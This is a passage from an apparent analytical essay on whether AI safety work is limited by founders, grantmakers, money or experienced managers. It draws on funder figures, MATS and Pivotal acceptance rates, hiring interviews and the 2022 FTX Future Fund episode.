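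Another commenter, who also wanted more good founders, could hardly think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, but was happy for less experienced people to join as partners. If this is the usual pattern, founders of research organisations come from the same small group as research leads. Each new organisation would then take an experienced person away from existing work, at least at first, and encouraging more junior people to found organisations would do little to help. An organiser from outside the field can take on hiring, money and premises, leaving the experienced co-founder free to lead research.

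Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought that connectors, who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. John Teichman of MATS commented that demand for connectors had been low because in most organisations the founder is the only connector and the rest of the staff are iterators. Surveys of vacancies will therefore tend to miss a shortage of founders. The organisations' forecast is only an expectation, but if it is correct, a connector with a new agenda and a few AI agents could start a useful group with far fewer juniors to supervise.

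## The view that money and grantmakers are the limit

Even a small group with a new agenda and a few AI agents needs funding. Several people who work for funders think the field's main difficulty is a shortage of grantmakers to match donors' money with the many projects that deserve it. If they are right, many organisations need only a grant to hire and supervise more people.

The evidence people cite most often comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, reported that its technical AI safety team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that the team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. Grants came to $40 million in 2024, and Mendel, who had joined the team a year earlier, expected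 more than $140 million in 2025. The team still had only three people investigating grants. (Some later posts credit the claim to Julian Hazell, who worked on a different team there.)

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports final totals of $46 million and $157 million, with the $157 million spread across more than 200 grants. Even if all three investigators had worked there throughout 2025, they would have averaged about $52 million and nearly 70 grants each.

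A funder that backs its best options first should see quality fall as it spends more. The team thought this had not happened, and that it had roughly tripled the money going to its very best projects as well as to its borderline ones. If a fifth of the money went to outstanding projects each year, they would have received about $9 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2025. The outstanding work funded by the extra $22 million must either have already existed but not been reviewed, or have been created with a grantmaker's help.

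Mendel's own account suggests that much of it did not exist. Grantmakers there spend most of their time getting better proposals, by writing calls for applications, pitching ideas to researchers and pushing applicants to be more ambitious. The researcher Jason Gross, for example, asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something much larger, and they went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematically verifying software. They told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

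Coefficient Giving's AI governance team had a similar experience. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post by the head of that team from late 2025, says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. The team therefore sometimes works out what a new organisation should do, searches for a founder and persuades them to take the money. This takes far more staff time than judging applications, which strengthens the case for more grantmakers. But it also requires founders, and the team would hardly need to search for them if many were already applying.

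### How much the tripling proves

The grantmakers themselves judged that impact per dollar had held steady, and Mendel published their judgement in a post inviting readers to apply for jobs on the team. They may well be right, since they know the projects better than anyone else. But many of the grants were less than a year old, so the judgement was mostly a forecast of what the research would achieve. It would be a much better test for an outside panel to rate a sample of the 2024 and 2025 grants in a few years, without knowing which year each came from.

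Other things changed besides the team's size. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, admits that the organisation spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024, and he gives two reasons. It had struggled to make senior hires, including a failed search for an experienced outsider to lead the work, and it had been disappointed by the returns on its earlier technical grants. The first reason is a shortage of grantmakers, but the second is a decision to hold back, and when a funder reverses such a decision, its grants will rise quickly whether or not it hires anyone.

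The projects may have improved too. According to the chief executive's letter, better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025, and a lack of funding and talent had replaced a lack of useful research approaches as the limit on the work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who started in 2021 also writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that opportunities in technical safety are significantly better than they were then. If the stock of good projects grew a lot between 2024 and 2025, impact per dollar could hold steady for one year of rapid growth and still fall in the next.

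The growth has continued so far. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for a wider portfolio that covers technical safety, security and field-building. Commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

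Hiring explains only part of this. Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations and required fewer approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute 12 days after their first conversation. It has also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, an established safety group. Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main constraint. Even so, a grantmaker can move much more money by making larger grants to fewer organisations.

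Some of the money also pays for higher salaries and more computing power, which need no extra supervision. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for both. The imaginary institute spends $4 million a year on its 20 researchers. If it raised their pay from $200,000 to $300,000 and gave each of them $100,000 of computing power, it would spend $8 million without hiring anyone. Its researchers might produce more, and fewer might leave for AI companies, but it could not supervise any more juniors than before. A rise in grants is therefore weak evidence that organisations have overcome the shortage of supervisors.

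### How many grantmakers there are

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Hazell made a rough personal estimate in spring 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of 11 funders from later that year, lists about 109 full-time staff, of whom 70 work at Coefficient Giving. The digest probably counts some people who support grantmaking without investigating grants themselves, so the two figures may be closer than they look. Many of the digest's numbers are best guesses.

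Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and runs its own funds, is the next largest employer on the list. It grew from four grantmakers to ten during 2025. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview's appeal for one of its funds, says that six of the ten worked on AI and four on nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The digest gives an estimate of about $350 million for 2026, with 13 staff on AI safety, which its compiler reached by doubling the growth in the first half of the year.

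The digest's figures imply that the amount of money moved per staff member varies widely between funders. Coefficient Giving would move about $14 million per person in 2026 and Longview $27 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, would move $125 million per person, because the digest expects it to give away $250 million with a staff of two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, would move less than $4 million per person. These organisations do different work, and the amount of money moved is a poor measure of the quality of a decision. Still, the range is so wide that an estimate of how many grantmakers it takes to give away a billion dollars means little unless it specifies the kind of grants.

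Before Anthropic's shares went on sale, new donors had supplied little of the money. *AI safety funder bulletin* points out that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) called the field profoundly underfunded and estimated that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change. Coefficient Giving also said it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar from Good Ventures, its main backer. It was therefore claiming a shortage of money, or at least of money from other donors, while asking donors who gave $250,000 a year or more to get in touch.

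### Five organisations that could each take $10 million

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was again advertising for grantmakers, and had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that when a post stays empty, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

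A commenter found this hard to believe, arguing that anyone familiar with the field could name organisations able to use more money. The commenter named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, and said each could absorb an extra $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already works in roughly this way. For a month or two, it takes on people who know the field, sometimes including the commenter, and they recommend millions of dollars in grants to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same instead of pleading for grantmakers, and that if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

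Coefficient Giving's reply gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget, but did not discuss the five groups, most of which it had already funded. It may lack the staff time to investigate every new request from a group it funded recently, or to reach a group waiting in its queue. A group may also want money from elsewhere so that it depends less on one funder. Or the group may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to beat Coefficient Giving's other options. In that last case the funder's standards are the only limit, and hiring another grantmaker would not change the decision.

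The reply also explained that most of the new staff time would go into developing strategy and finding founders for new organisations, which is much slower than answering applications. The commenter's quick method might therefore work well for increasing grants to established groups but badly for creating new ones. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes in the annual letter that these two activities compete for the same staff, and that new organisations take far more work per dollar at first but may be able to use much larger sums later.

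### Money or senior judgement

Good grantmakers, like research leads, need research taste. They must also judge whether a team can answer the question it has chosen. Mendel's team looks for people who could succeed in a research career and who know technical safety well, but most such people prefer to stay in research. When the team offered Mendel the job, it had no other candidates left. It hoped to fill three or four posts in the next round but doubted it would find enough people who met its standard. It was willing to lower that standard slightly, but feared lowering it much further would do slow, widespread damage.

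One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those subjects much less well. On this account, each new grantmaker uses their knowledge of a subject to open up an area of research that the funder had been neglecting. Someone without that knowledge could not do this by processing applications faster.

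Coefficient Giving's staff do not agree on how senior new hires must be. Hazell, in a comment on *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, wrote that bright young applicants are easy to find, but that there is a shortage of people with perhaps six or more years of experience who can manage others, set a programme's direction and build a team. The May 2026 reply partly disagreed, saying that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university and citing four such recruits who had moved a lot of money and helped to set strategy within 18 months. (Another commenter noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.) The reply added, however, that Coefficient Giving can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers to manage them.

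This closely matches MATS's account of research organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an AI governance grantmaker's view that moving an experienced safety researcher into grantmaking often does more harm than good, because other organisations need that person so badly. The grantmaker thought it usually better to hire someone young and committed and let them learn, though the grantmaker had also started young. Longview seems to be trying both approaches. In *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026), it invites applicants at every level of seniority and gives more weight to the level they could reach in three to six months than to their current one.

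Higher pay might bring in more experienced people. Coefficient Giving says in its letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. It will not match that, though it is considering changes to make its pay more competitive. The Longview job pays between $132,000 and $264,000 or more, including pension contributions. If a grantmaker really moves $30 million a year, a $1 million package would cost about 3% of that. Funders may have good reasons not to offer it, such as fairness to other staff or a fear of attracting people who care mainly about the salary. But until they try, nobody can be sure that no salary would attract the people they need.

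Another possibility is for researchers to make grants part-time. One critic of Coefficient Giving, commenting on Mendel's post, thought most of its grantmakers lacked a deep understanding of the hardest technical problems, and had sent it a list of about ten people who had one. Many of them did not want to give up research but would be interested in regranting, in which a funder gives someone a budget to pass on to projects of their choice. Coefficient Giving sometimes uses regranting, but its chief executive doubts that it saves much labour, since it mostly moves the work from one organisation's staff to another's. That objection is weaker for researchers who would never join the staff but could spare a few hours a week.

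Grantmakers are a tighter limit than research leads only where well-led projects lack money. A person with good research taste who moved $30 million as a grantmaker could fund 150 researchers for a year at $200,000 each. As a research lead, the same person could supervise five. Grantmaking looks far better if the 150 researchers already have supervisors or don't need them. If they all need supervision in teams of five, however, the grants will do little good until the organisations find 30 more leads.

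### Research non-profits and advocacy groups

Money may be more of a limit for organisations that try to influence law and public opinion than for research groups. *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an essay addressed to individual donors, argues that research groups have hundreds of millions of dollars coming in, which grantmakers already struggle to spend, while advocacy groups are badly short of money. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000.

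American tax law helps explain the gap. Gifts to ordinary charities, or 501(c)(3) organisations, are tax-deductible, but the law strictly limits how much those charities can lobby. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. The essay therefore proposes that donors instead give a 501(c)(4) organisation a smaller sum that costs them the same after tax.

Comparing $100 million with $310,000 exaggerates the imbalance, because it sets a whole industry against a single organisation. The other side also has money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. In October 2025 a commenter on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* believed that the advocacy group AIPN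 already had funding for most of 2026, though the commenter still thought extra gifts would do good.

Policy groups also have to consider who funds them. According to Coefficient Giving, a conservative think tank in Washington gains more from conservative donors, and a group working on European law gains more from European ones. Good Ventures is unwilling to support some right-of-centre groups. Many of the best organisations also want to keep any one funder below half of their budget, so they may be short of money even when their largest funder has plenty. A dollar from a new donor can then allow them to accept another from Good Ventures.

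Advocacy groups can recruit from a much larger pool, because thousands of people outside AI safety know how to lobby or run a campaign, and they do not need a research lead to supervise them. More money should therefore lead to more work fairly quickly, although groups still have to hire the right people. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, closed in 2025. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* attributes the closure partly to funders, who it says prefer research and set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy, but also to the group's own hiring mistakes.

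### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety funding has risen suddenly once before. In early 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, began making large grants to AI safety and other causes through its Future Fund. People in the field recall that this perhaps doubled the money available for AI safety. Many left their jobs to start organisations or do research, including some who had been earning high salaries in order to give much of the money away. New projects appeared within months, as one would expect if money had been the limit.

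FTX went bankrupt that November, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, committed fraud on a huge scale. According to Transformer, non-profits that had counted on grants from the fund did not receive them, and some had to return money they already had. Total funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people now depended on it. The remaining funders could be much choosier, and projects that might have won support a year earlier no longer did. In 2023 two small funding schemes, the Nonlinear Network and Lightspeed Grants, received about 500 and 600 applications respectively for fairly modest sums.

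The episode lasted less than a year, too short to tell whether the new projects were any good or whether their founders could have built lasting teams. It does show that money can bring people into the field much faster than it can give them security. Someone who has given up a career to start an organisation cannot easily reverse that decision when a donor disappears.

Gifts from Anthropic's staff would carry less of this risk. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. But the founders' pledges are revocable and the share price can fall, so an organisation that hires in expectation of this money could still run out. Waiting also has a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because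 they need time to hire and plan. Its longer grants, such as two years of funding for Redwood and three for the research group Epoch AI, let organisations start hiring and planning with money already committed.

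## Whether experienced people are missing or turned away: evidence from hiring rounds

Funding a manager's salary does little good if the employer rejects everyone who applies. Many people who have tried to enter AI safety in mid-career believe this often happens. They think the field already attracts people who can run teams, recruit staff and coach juniors, but turns them away because they know too little about AI safety, have nobody in the field to vouch for them, or cannot show that they share its values. gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, calls what these applicants lack "context", and thinks its absence explains why some applicants with the right skills fail at an early stage.

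Interviews from 2026 with 18 such professionals give the most detail. They had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law, government and healthcare, and 13 of them called this the most complicated career change they had made. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another, with ten years in product management, was told that applicants should show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Seven reached a point where it no longer seemed sustainable to keep trying.

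The same interviewers spoke to seven organisation leaders and recruiters, whose accounts partly agree. Five people on the hiring side described testing applicants' values by asking about events they had attended, programmes they had joined and vocabulary they knew. Three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to go straight to the next stage.

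Most of the career-changers came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. Many had also received little or no feedback, and an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether the employer wanted more context or found someone better.

Personal connections clearly help. In an earlier set of interviews with AI safety organisations, nearly all the participants said or implied that they usually filled non-research posts through someone they already knew. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel discussion on getting into the field, also says that "referrals and ecosystem fluency do most of the work". A manager from outside the field may have excellent references from people the employer has never heard of.

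Many people outside the field also seem worth approaching. The reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* who pointed to organisers in other movements estimated that there are tens of thousands of them, citing the Sierra Club, an American environmental group with chapters in every state. The reader wrote that if AI safety organisations are content with the people they have, they should say so and stop claiming that experienced organisers don't exist. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that in May 2026 a former Google employee appealed on LinkedIn to technology workers who had lost their jobs, and received 27 calls in 24 hours. The calls show interest, but not how many of the callers could manage a research team.

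### Why employers ask for more than management experience

Some employers have tried experienced outsiders and been disappointed. An AI governance grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that funders often have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced one from outside the community, and that choosing the outsider does not always turn out well. The reviewer heard of a similar problem in senior operations, where most available candidates are either juniors who share the organisation's aims or seniors who do not. Neither account includes the number of outsiders tried or the number who failed.

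One organisation in the 2026 interviews found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. A candidate whose background seemed less relevant did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. This gives employers reason to distrust CVs but little reason to avoid outsiders. If CVs predict performance poorly, an employer that rejects people on their CVs will turn away some good managers along with the bad ones.

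A better argument for caution applies to organisations that expect to grow. Someone who has run a small AI safety group commented that an employer hiring an outsider for a narrow job can either limit how far that person may rise, which may cause resentment, or insist from the start on someone who shares its values and understands strategy. An accountant may be happy to stay in that role, but a programme manager in a group of ten may be setting its direction two years later, when it has 40 staff.

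Employers may also care more about applicants' beliefs than their knowledge of the field. One commenter on hiring did not mind whether applicants knew the field's jargon, people or events, but considered it very important that they had thought about AI risk and took it seriously. A good manager can learn the jargon in a few weeks, but may never come to share the concern. Questions about conferences and courses are a poor test of that concern because they favour people who have had the time and money to attend.

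*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) suggests that organisers should stop waiting for mid-career people to apply. They would pick people with strong records, give them about a week's reading and a weekend workshop, help them get a grant while they changed career, and match them with advisers or a co-founder. An event called Praxis has already tried the first part with champion debaters, chosen from competition results. One commenter doubted that such brief preparation would be enough for most jobs, and saw some value in making entry difficult, since the people who persist are likely to be committed. The commenter accepted, however, that family duties could stop someone equally committed. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to find managers, because people with 15 years' experience are more likely than new graduates to have children and a mortgage.

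How cautious an employer should be depends on how much harm a bad hire would do and how long the employer would have to wait for a safer one. Suppose a good manager does 12 months' work in the first year. The employer can hire an outsider now, or wait eight months for a candidate it trusts, who will do four months' work before the year ends. If the outsider fails, the team loses four months' work and the post stays empty for the rest of the year. If the outsider succeeds with probability *p*, hiring them yields an expected 12*p* − 4(1 − *p*) months' work, which is more than the four months from waiting when *p* is above one half. If the team would lose 12 months' work from a failure instead of four, *p* has to be above two thirds.

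Employers in AI safety often seem to act as though a bad hire were very harmful or very likely. Applicants in the 2026 interviews had met organisations that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. A commenter who had worked in financial and professional services said that firms there treat bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving posts open. But those firms usually find out fairly soon whether a manager is good, while a safety group may take years to learn that a manager steered it towards useless research.

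### How many people apply and how many get in

Fellowships publish the best figures on acceptance rates. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship in London, says that programmes like its own accept 1% to 5% of applicants and that it usually accepts around 3%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 programme received offers.

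Employers publish less about their hiring rounds. Kairos says that many non-research posts draw only a handful of qualified applicants out of hundreds, while a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. In a comment on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, someone who appears to work at 80,000 Hours recalled a record of about 500 applicants for a round to hire careers advisers. The commenter added that many other useful jobs probably get few or no applications from readers of the forum where the post appeared.

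| Role | Year | Applicants | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | Summer 2022 | Not given | 33% accepted | *AI safety undervalues founders* |
| MATS fellow | Summer 2025 | Not given | 4.3% accepted | *AI safety undervalues founders* |
| MATS fellow | Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% received offers | MATS |
| Pivotal fellow | 2026 | Not given | About 3% accepted | Pivotal |
| Fellow on many research programmes | 2026 | Thousands at a few programmes | Below 3% accepted | *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* |
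| MATS mentor | Summer 2022 | Not given | 100% accepted | *AI safety undervalues founders* |
| MATS mentor | Winter 2026 | Not given | 27% accepted | *AI safety undervalues founders* |
| MATS mentor | Summer 2026 | 275 | About 20% accepted | Into AI Safety |
| Research posts | 2026 | Not given | Dozens qualified per post | Kairos |
| Non-research posts | 2026 | Hundreds per post | 0 to 5 qualified per post | Kairos |
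| Special projects post at one organisation | 2026 | 670 | One post | Interviews with career-changers and employers |
| 80,000 Hours careers adviser | Not given | About 500 | Not given | *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* |

Low acceptance rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to many programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but together they have room for 300 people, or 30%. The rate also depends on whom the organisers count as applicants. Kidd's 4.3% for MATS in summer 2025 rises to about 7% without counting people who started an application but never finished it.

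A low acceptance rate also does not show that the rejected applicants were good enough. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 15 and 20 fellowships prepare people for AI governance and policy work. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few still left places empty. Their organisers presumably thought that the next applicant would gain or contribute too little to justify the cost. They may have been right, but according to the review, even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

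MATS received 2,203 first applications, and a language model screened them and passed 1,991. MATS then used scores for skills and experience to narrow the group to 804, who applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list, so about 16% of those who applied to mentors received offers.

MATS also discounted experience from other fields when it scored applicants. For experimental research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the mentor's work, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. An applicant with 80 out of 100 on every part would score 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience (0.5 × 80 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 80).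 Full marks for technical execution and soft skills would raise the score with distant experience only to 74.

Such a discount may be sensible for a short research fellowship, which leaves people little time to learn a new subject. It would be much harder to defend for a job that is mainly planning, coaching and recruitment. Employers rarely publish the weights they use when hiring managers, so an outsider cannot know whether they apply a similar discount.

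Kairos's count of 0 to 5 qualified applicants raises the same difficulty, because its core requirements were general competence, a strong commitment to the field's aims and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. Suppose 300 people applied for a programme manager's post and 30 could do the work well, but only three of those 30 also had the required commitment and knowledge. The employer would report a shortage, and the other 27 would report that the field turns good managers away. Both reports would be accurate, even if many more managers applied with the same mix of backgrounds.

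The employer may not even find the 30. In the 2026 interviews, one person said that some recruiters spend 30 seconds on a CV. Recruiters also complained that some applicants had used AI to tailor their CVs so closely to the advert that they could not discuss the experience they had listed. An unfamiliar but truthful CV can easily be overlooked among these, and a recruiter with 670 applications has good reason to rely on a colleague's recommendation.

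A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* said that their AI safety organisation had a flood of qualified candidates in a recent hiring round and turned down people with both exceptional talent and exceptional persistence. The commenter did not say what the job was. If it was in research, the contrast with Kairos's experience would be unsurprising.

### Searches for managers and executives

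There are far fewer figures for experienced research managers. In April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were its most important hire and that its growth was likely to be "bottlenecked on management capacity", in a passage quoted by a commenter on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. This is useful evidence because Anthropic could pay very well. But the team did not say how many managers had applied or why it had rejected them.

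MATS does not appear to expect a long search for its own research managers. It asked people to apply by 20 October 2026 for a job starting in January 2027, and a gap of two to three months is fairly ordinary for a professional job. It also plans to keep hiring for later programmes. MATS may still struggle to fill the posts, since the advert shows only the timeline it hopes for.

MATS has raised its pay for research managers somewhat. An older advert offered $48 to $82 an hour, or about $100,000 to $171,000 for a year of 40-hour weeks. The current range in Berkeley is $130,000 to $180,000, so the bottom has risen by about 30% and the top by about 5%. An employer might raise pay this way to attract less experienced managers or to compete with starting pay elsewhere. It does not look like employers are bidding against each other for the most experienced managers. Some of the increase is probably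 due to inflation, and pay for other MATS staff may have risen as much.

Coefficient Giving's unsuccessful search for an experienced outsider to lead its technical safety grants is the clearest known hiring failure at a senior level. But the search was so specialised that it is weak evidence of whether a 20-person institute could find a head of operations.

Several organisations have found experienced people outside AI safety. Chris Akin joined Apollo Research as chief operating officer shortly after it began. Commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* agreed that Akin had a lot of professional experience, though one found no earlier AI safety work on Akin's LinkedIn profile. Joping Chai, Apollo's people and operations manager, came from a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's public service. MATS's team page lists a former executive of the technology companies Monzo and Snyk.

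These cases show that some outsiders are hired, but they are a poor guide to how often outsiders succeed, because organisations do not advertise the ones who left after six months. Akin and Chai were hired to run an organisation or look after its people, and neither had to choose its research agenda. The case that employers are turning away usable managers is fairly strong for that kind of job, but much weaker for research leads, who need years of research to develop their judgement.

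### Marius Hobbhahn's argument in 2023

People were already complaining that AI safety organisations rejected too many capable people before the present rise in funding. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently co-founded Apollo Research, argued that the field needed many more organisations because the existing ones could not employ everyone worth hiring. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new groups.

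Hobbhahn guessed that for every available place there were two people who could contribute within about a month, and 20 who could do so within six months with decent mentoring. He had no formal method, and based his guess on Apollo's applications, rejections from training programmes and AI companies, and conversations with other employers. He also acknowledged that, as the founder of a new organisation, he would naturally think the field needed more new organisations.

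In reply to those who said that mentors were the real limit, he argued that many potential mentors worked at large AI companies and spent little time guiding newcomers, and that some fairly junior people already had the management experience or research instincts to mentor others. He thought people could learn research leadership by trying it, perhaps by first extending someone else's agenda. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. Little would be lost if half the groups failed, he thought, because most of their members would otherwise have had no job in AI safety.

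Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical safety research, replied that new organisations with young, inexperienced founders often ran into complications. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training. Another reader thought that anyone able to found an organisation could probably be a middle or senior manager in an existing one, and would do more good there. Hobbhahn answered that existing organisations were hiring too slowly to give such people teams, and might have no room for an unusual research agenda.

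Hobbhahn noticed the same selective hiring that MATS described two years later, but explained it differently. He thought employers could insist on people who would contribute from the first day because they had so many applicants to choose from. MATS thinks they insist on it because nobody has time to train new hires. Both explanations can be true, in which case more applicants would make employers choosier without giving them more capacity to train people.

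His evidence is strongest for researchers and engineers, some of whom had years of experience in machine learning, and weaker for managers. He did mention that he had worried about finding operations staff before starting Apollo, but had stopped worrying because plenty of good ones wanted to enter the field. That is hard to reconcile with the later reports of almost no qualified applicants, unless operations people have become scarcer, employers have raised their requirements, or Apollo was better at attracting them.

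### The mentors MATS did not place

MATS, a large fellowship, accepted 27% of would-be mentors for winter 2026 and about 20% for the following summer. Of the evidence from hiring rounds, these figures are the hardest to reconcile with the view that senior supervision is the field's tightest limit. If few people could supervise junior researchers, one would expect MATS to take nearly every capable mentor it could get.

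The fall from 100% in 2022 exaggerates the change. On Into AI Safety, Kidd described choosing early mentors whose writing had been influential or who happened to work in the same offices. The 100% therefore seems to cover people MATS had largely picked in advance, while the 2026 rates come from a much more open competition.

For summer 2026, MATS asked 30 advisers to review 275 mentor applications. It accepted roughly the top 10%, rejected the bottom 40%, and chose among the rest partly on ratings from earlier fellows and staff and partly to cover neglected areas of research. It accepted about 55 people in all and rejected about 110 outright, so it seriously considered about 110 others but did not take them. Kidd's estimate that 100 to 150 mentors met the standard without getting a place is therefore plausible for a single round, although Kidd may have meant the total over several years.

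Kidd's revised growth figures also count against a worsening shortage of mentors. The original version of *AI safety undervalues founders* had fellow applications growing faster than mentor applications, but the May 2026 version reverses the order. In the newer figures, mentor applications grow 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, so the number of would-be mentors for each would-be fellow rises by about 22% a year (2.2 ÷ 1.8 = 1.22).

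One commenter on the founders post disputed MATS's choice of mentors, complaining that it had dropped people who worked on the most important technical problems and replaced them with people working on easy but useless ones. Kidd said that this referred to two mentors, both of whom did important research, and that MATS had considered expert advice and feedback from past fellows in making the decision. If the commenter is right, the pool of 110 contains fewer useful supervisors than it seems, though it might also contain some whom MATS undervalued.

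Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than leading a team. A team lead also has to hire people, keep them working toward a common goal, deal with those who struggle, and stay when a project fails.

Part-time mentors could still supply a large amount of supervision. If each of the 110 gave three hours a week to one junior, together they would provide 330 hours a week, as much as 22 leads with 15 hours each for supervision. But five juniors with five part-time mentors would probably run five separate projects, and an institute would still need someone to decide whether those projects belonged together and which to stop.

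The standard for part-time mentoring can also be quite low. Some MATS fellows have mentored for AI Safety Camp or SPAR, two less time-intensive programmes, during or shortly after their own fellowship. SPAR, which is remote and open to part-time participants, accepted about 300 people in one round, about three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants' research has considerably less impact on average than that of MATS fellows. The programmes attract different people, so any difference may not be due to the mentoring.

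Nobody seems to know how many capable mentors would leave their jobs to run a team. MATS could find out by asking the 110 mentors it turned away whether they would lead a full-time group of five, at what salary, and what would stop them. If 20 of them said they would, new institutes could have room for another 100 junior researchers.

### How to tell absence from rejection

A post can stay empty for a year either because nobody suitable applies or because the employer turns suitable people down, so a long vacancy is not evidence for one explanation over the other. To tell them apart, employers would need to record why each candidate left the process. If most experienced applicants fail a practical test of the work, good managers are scarce among those applying. If many pass but are then rejected over references, values or knowledge of the field, employers are turning away people who can do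 at least the managerial part of the job.

An employer that screens for context first never learns how many of the people it rejected at that stage could have done the work. Long hiring processes also lead some experienced people to stop applying, so a later round with few senior applicants may be mistaken for evidence that such people do not exist.

Pay is more informative, because a true shortage should raise managers' pay faster than other staff's. If managers' pay stays level while hundreds apply, either employers do not need managers very badly or they doubt that higher salaries would attract acceptable candidates. MATS's pay range has changed too little, and the comparison with other jobs is too uncertain, to tell which explanation is right.

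The most direct evidence would come from trying out applicants who would normally be rejected. An organisation could take 40 experienced applicants it would usually turn down for lack of context, choose ten at random and give them a paid four-week trial alongside its preferred candidates. Those judging the results should not know who was in which group. If the ten did nearly as well as the preferred candidates, the organisation would have good reason to relax its requirements. It should also check on those it hired after a year or two, because a lack of commitment or strategic judgement might not show in four weeks.

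MATS already collects data that could help answer a related question, whether it turns away good researchers from distant fields. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares fellows' applications to three earlier programmes with their mentors' later ratings of their skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. The ratings cover only people who got in, so they cannot show directly how rejected applicants would have done. But MATS could compare fellows from distant fields with fellows from directly relevant ones who had the same final score after the discount for distance. If those from distant fields earned clearly better ratings, the discount was too harsh, and MATS probably turned away others like them.

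## What the growth of safety organisations shows

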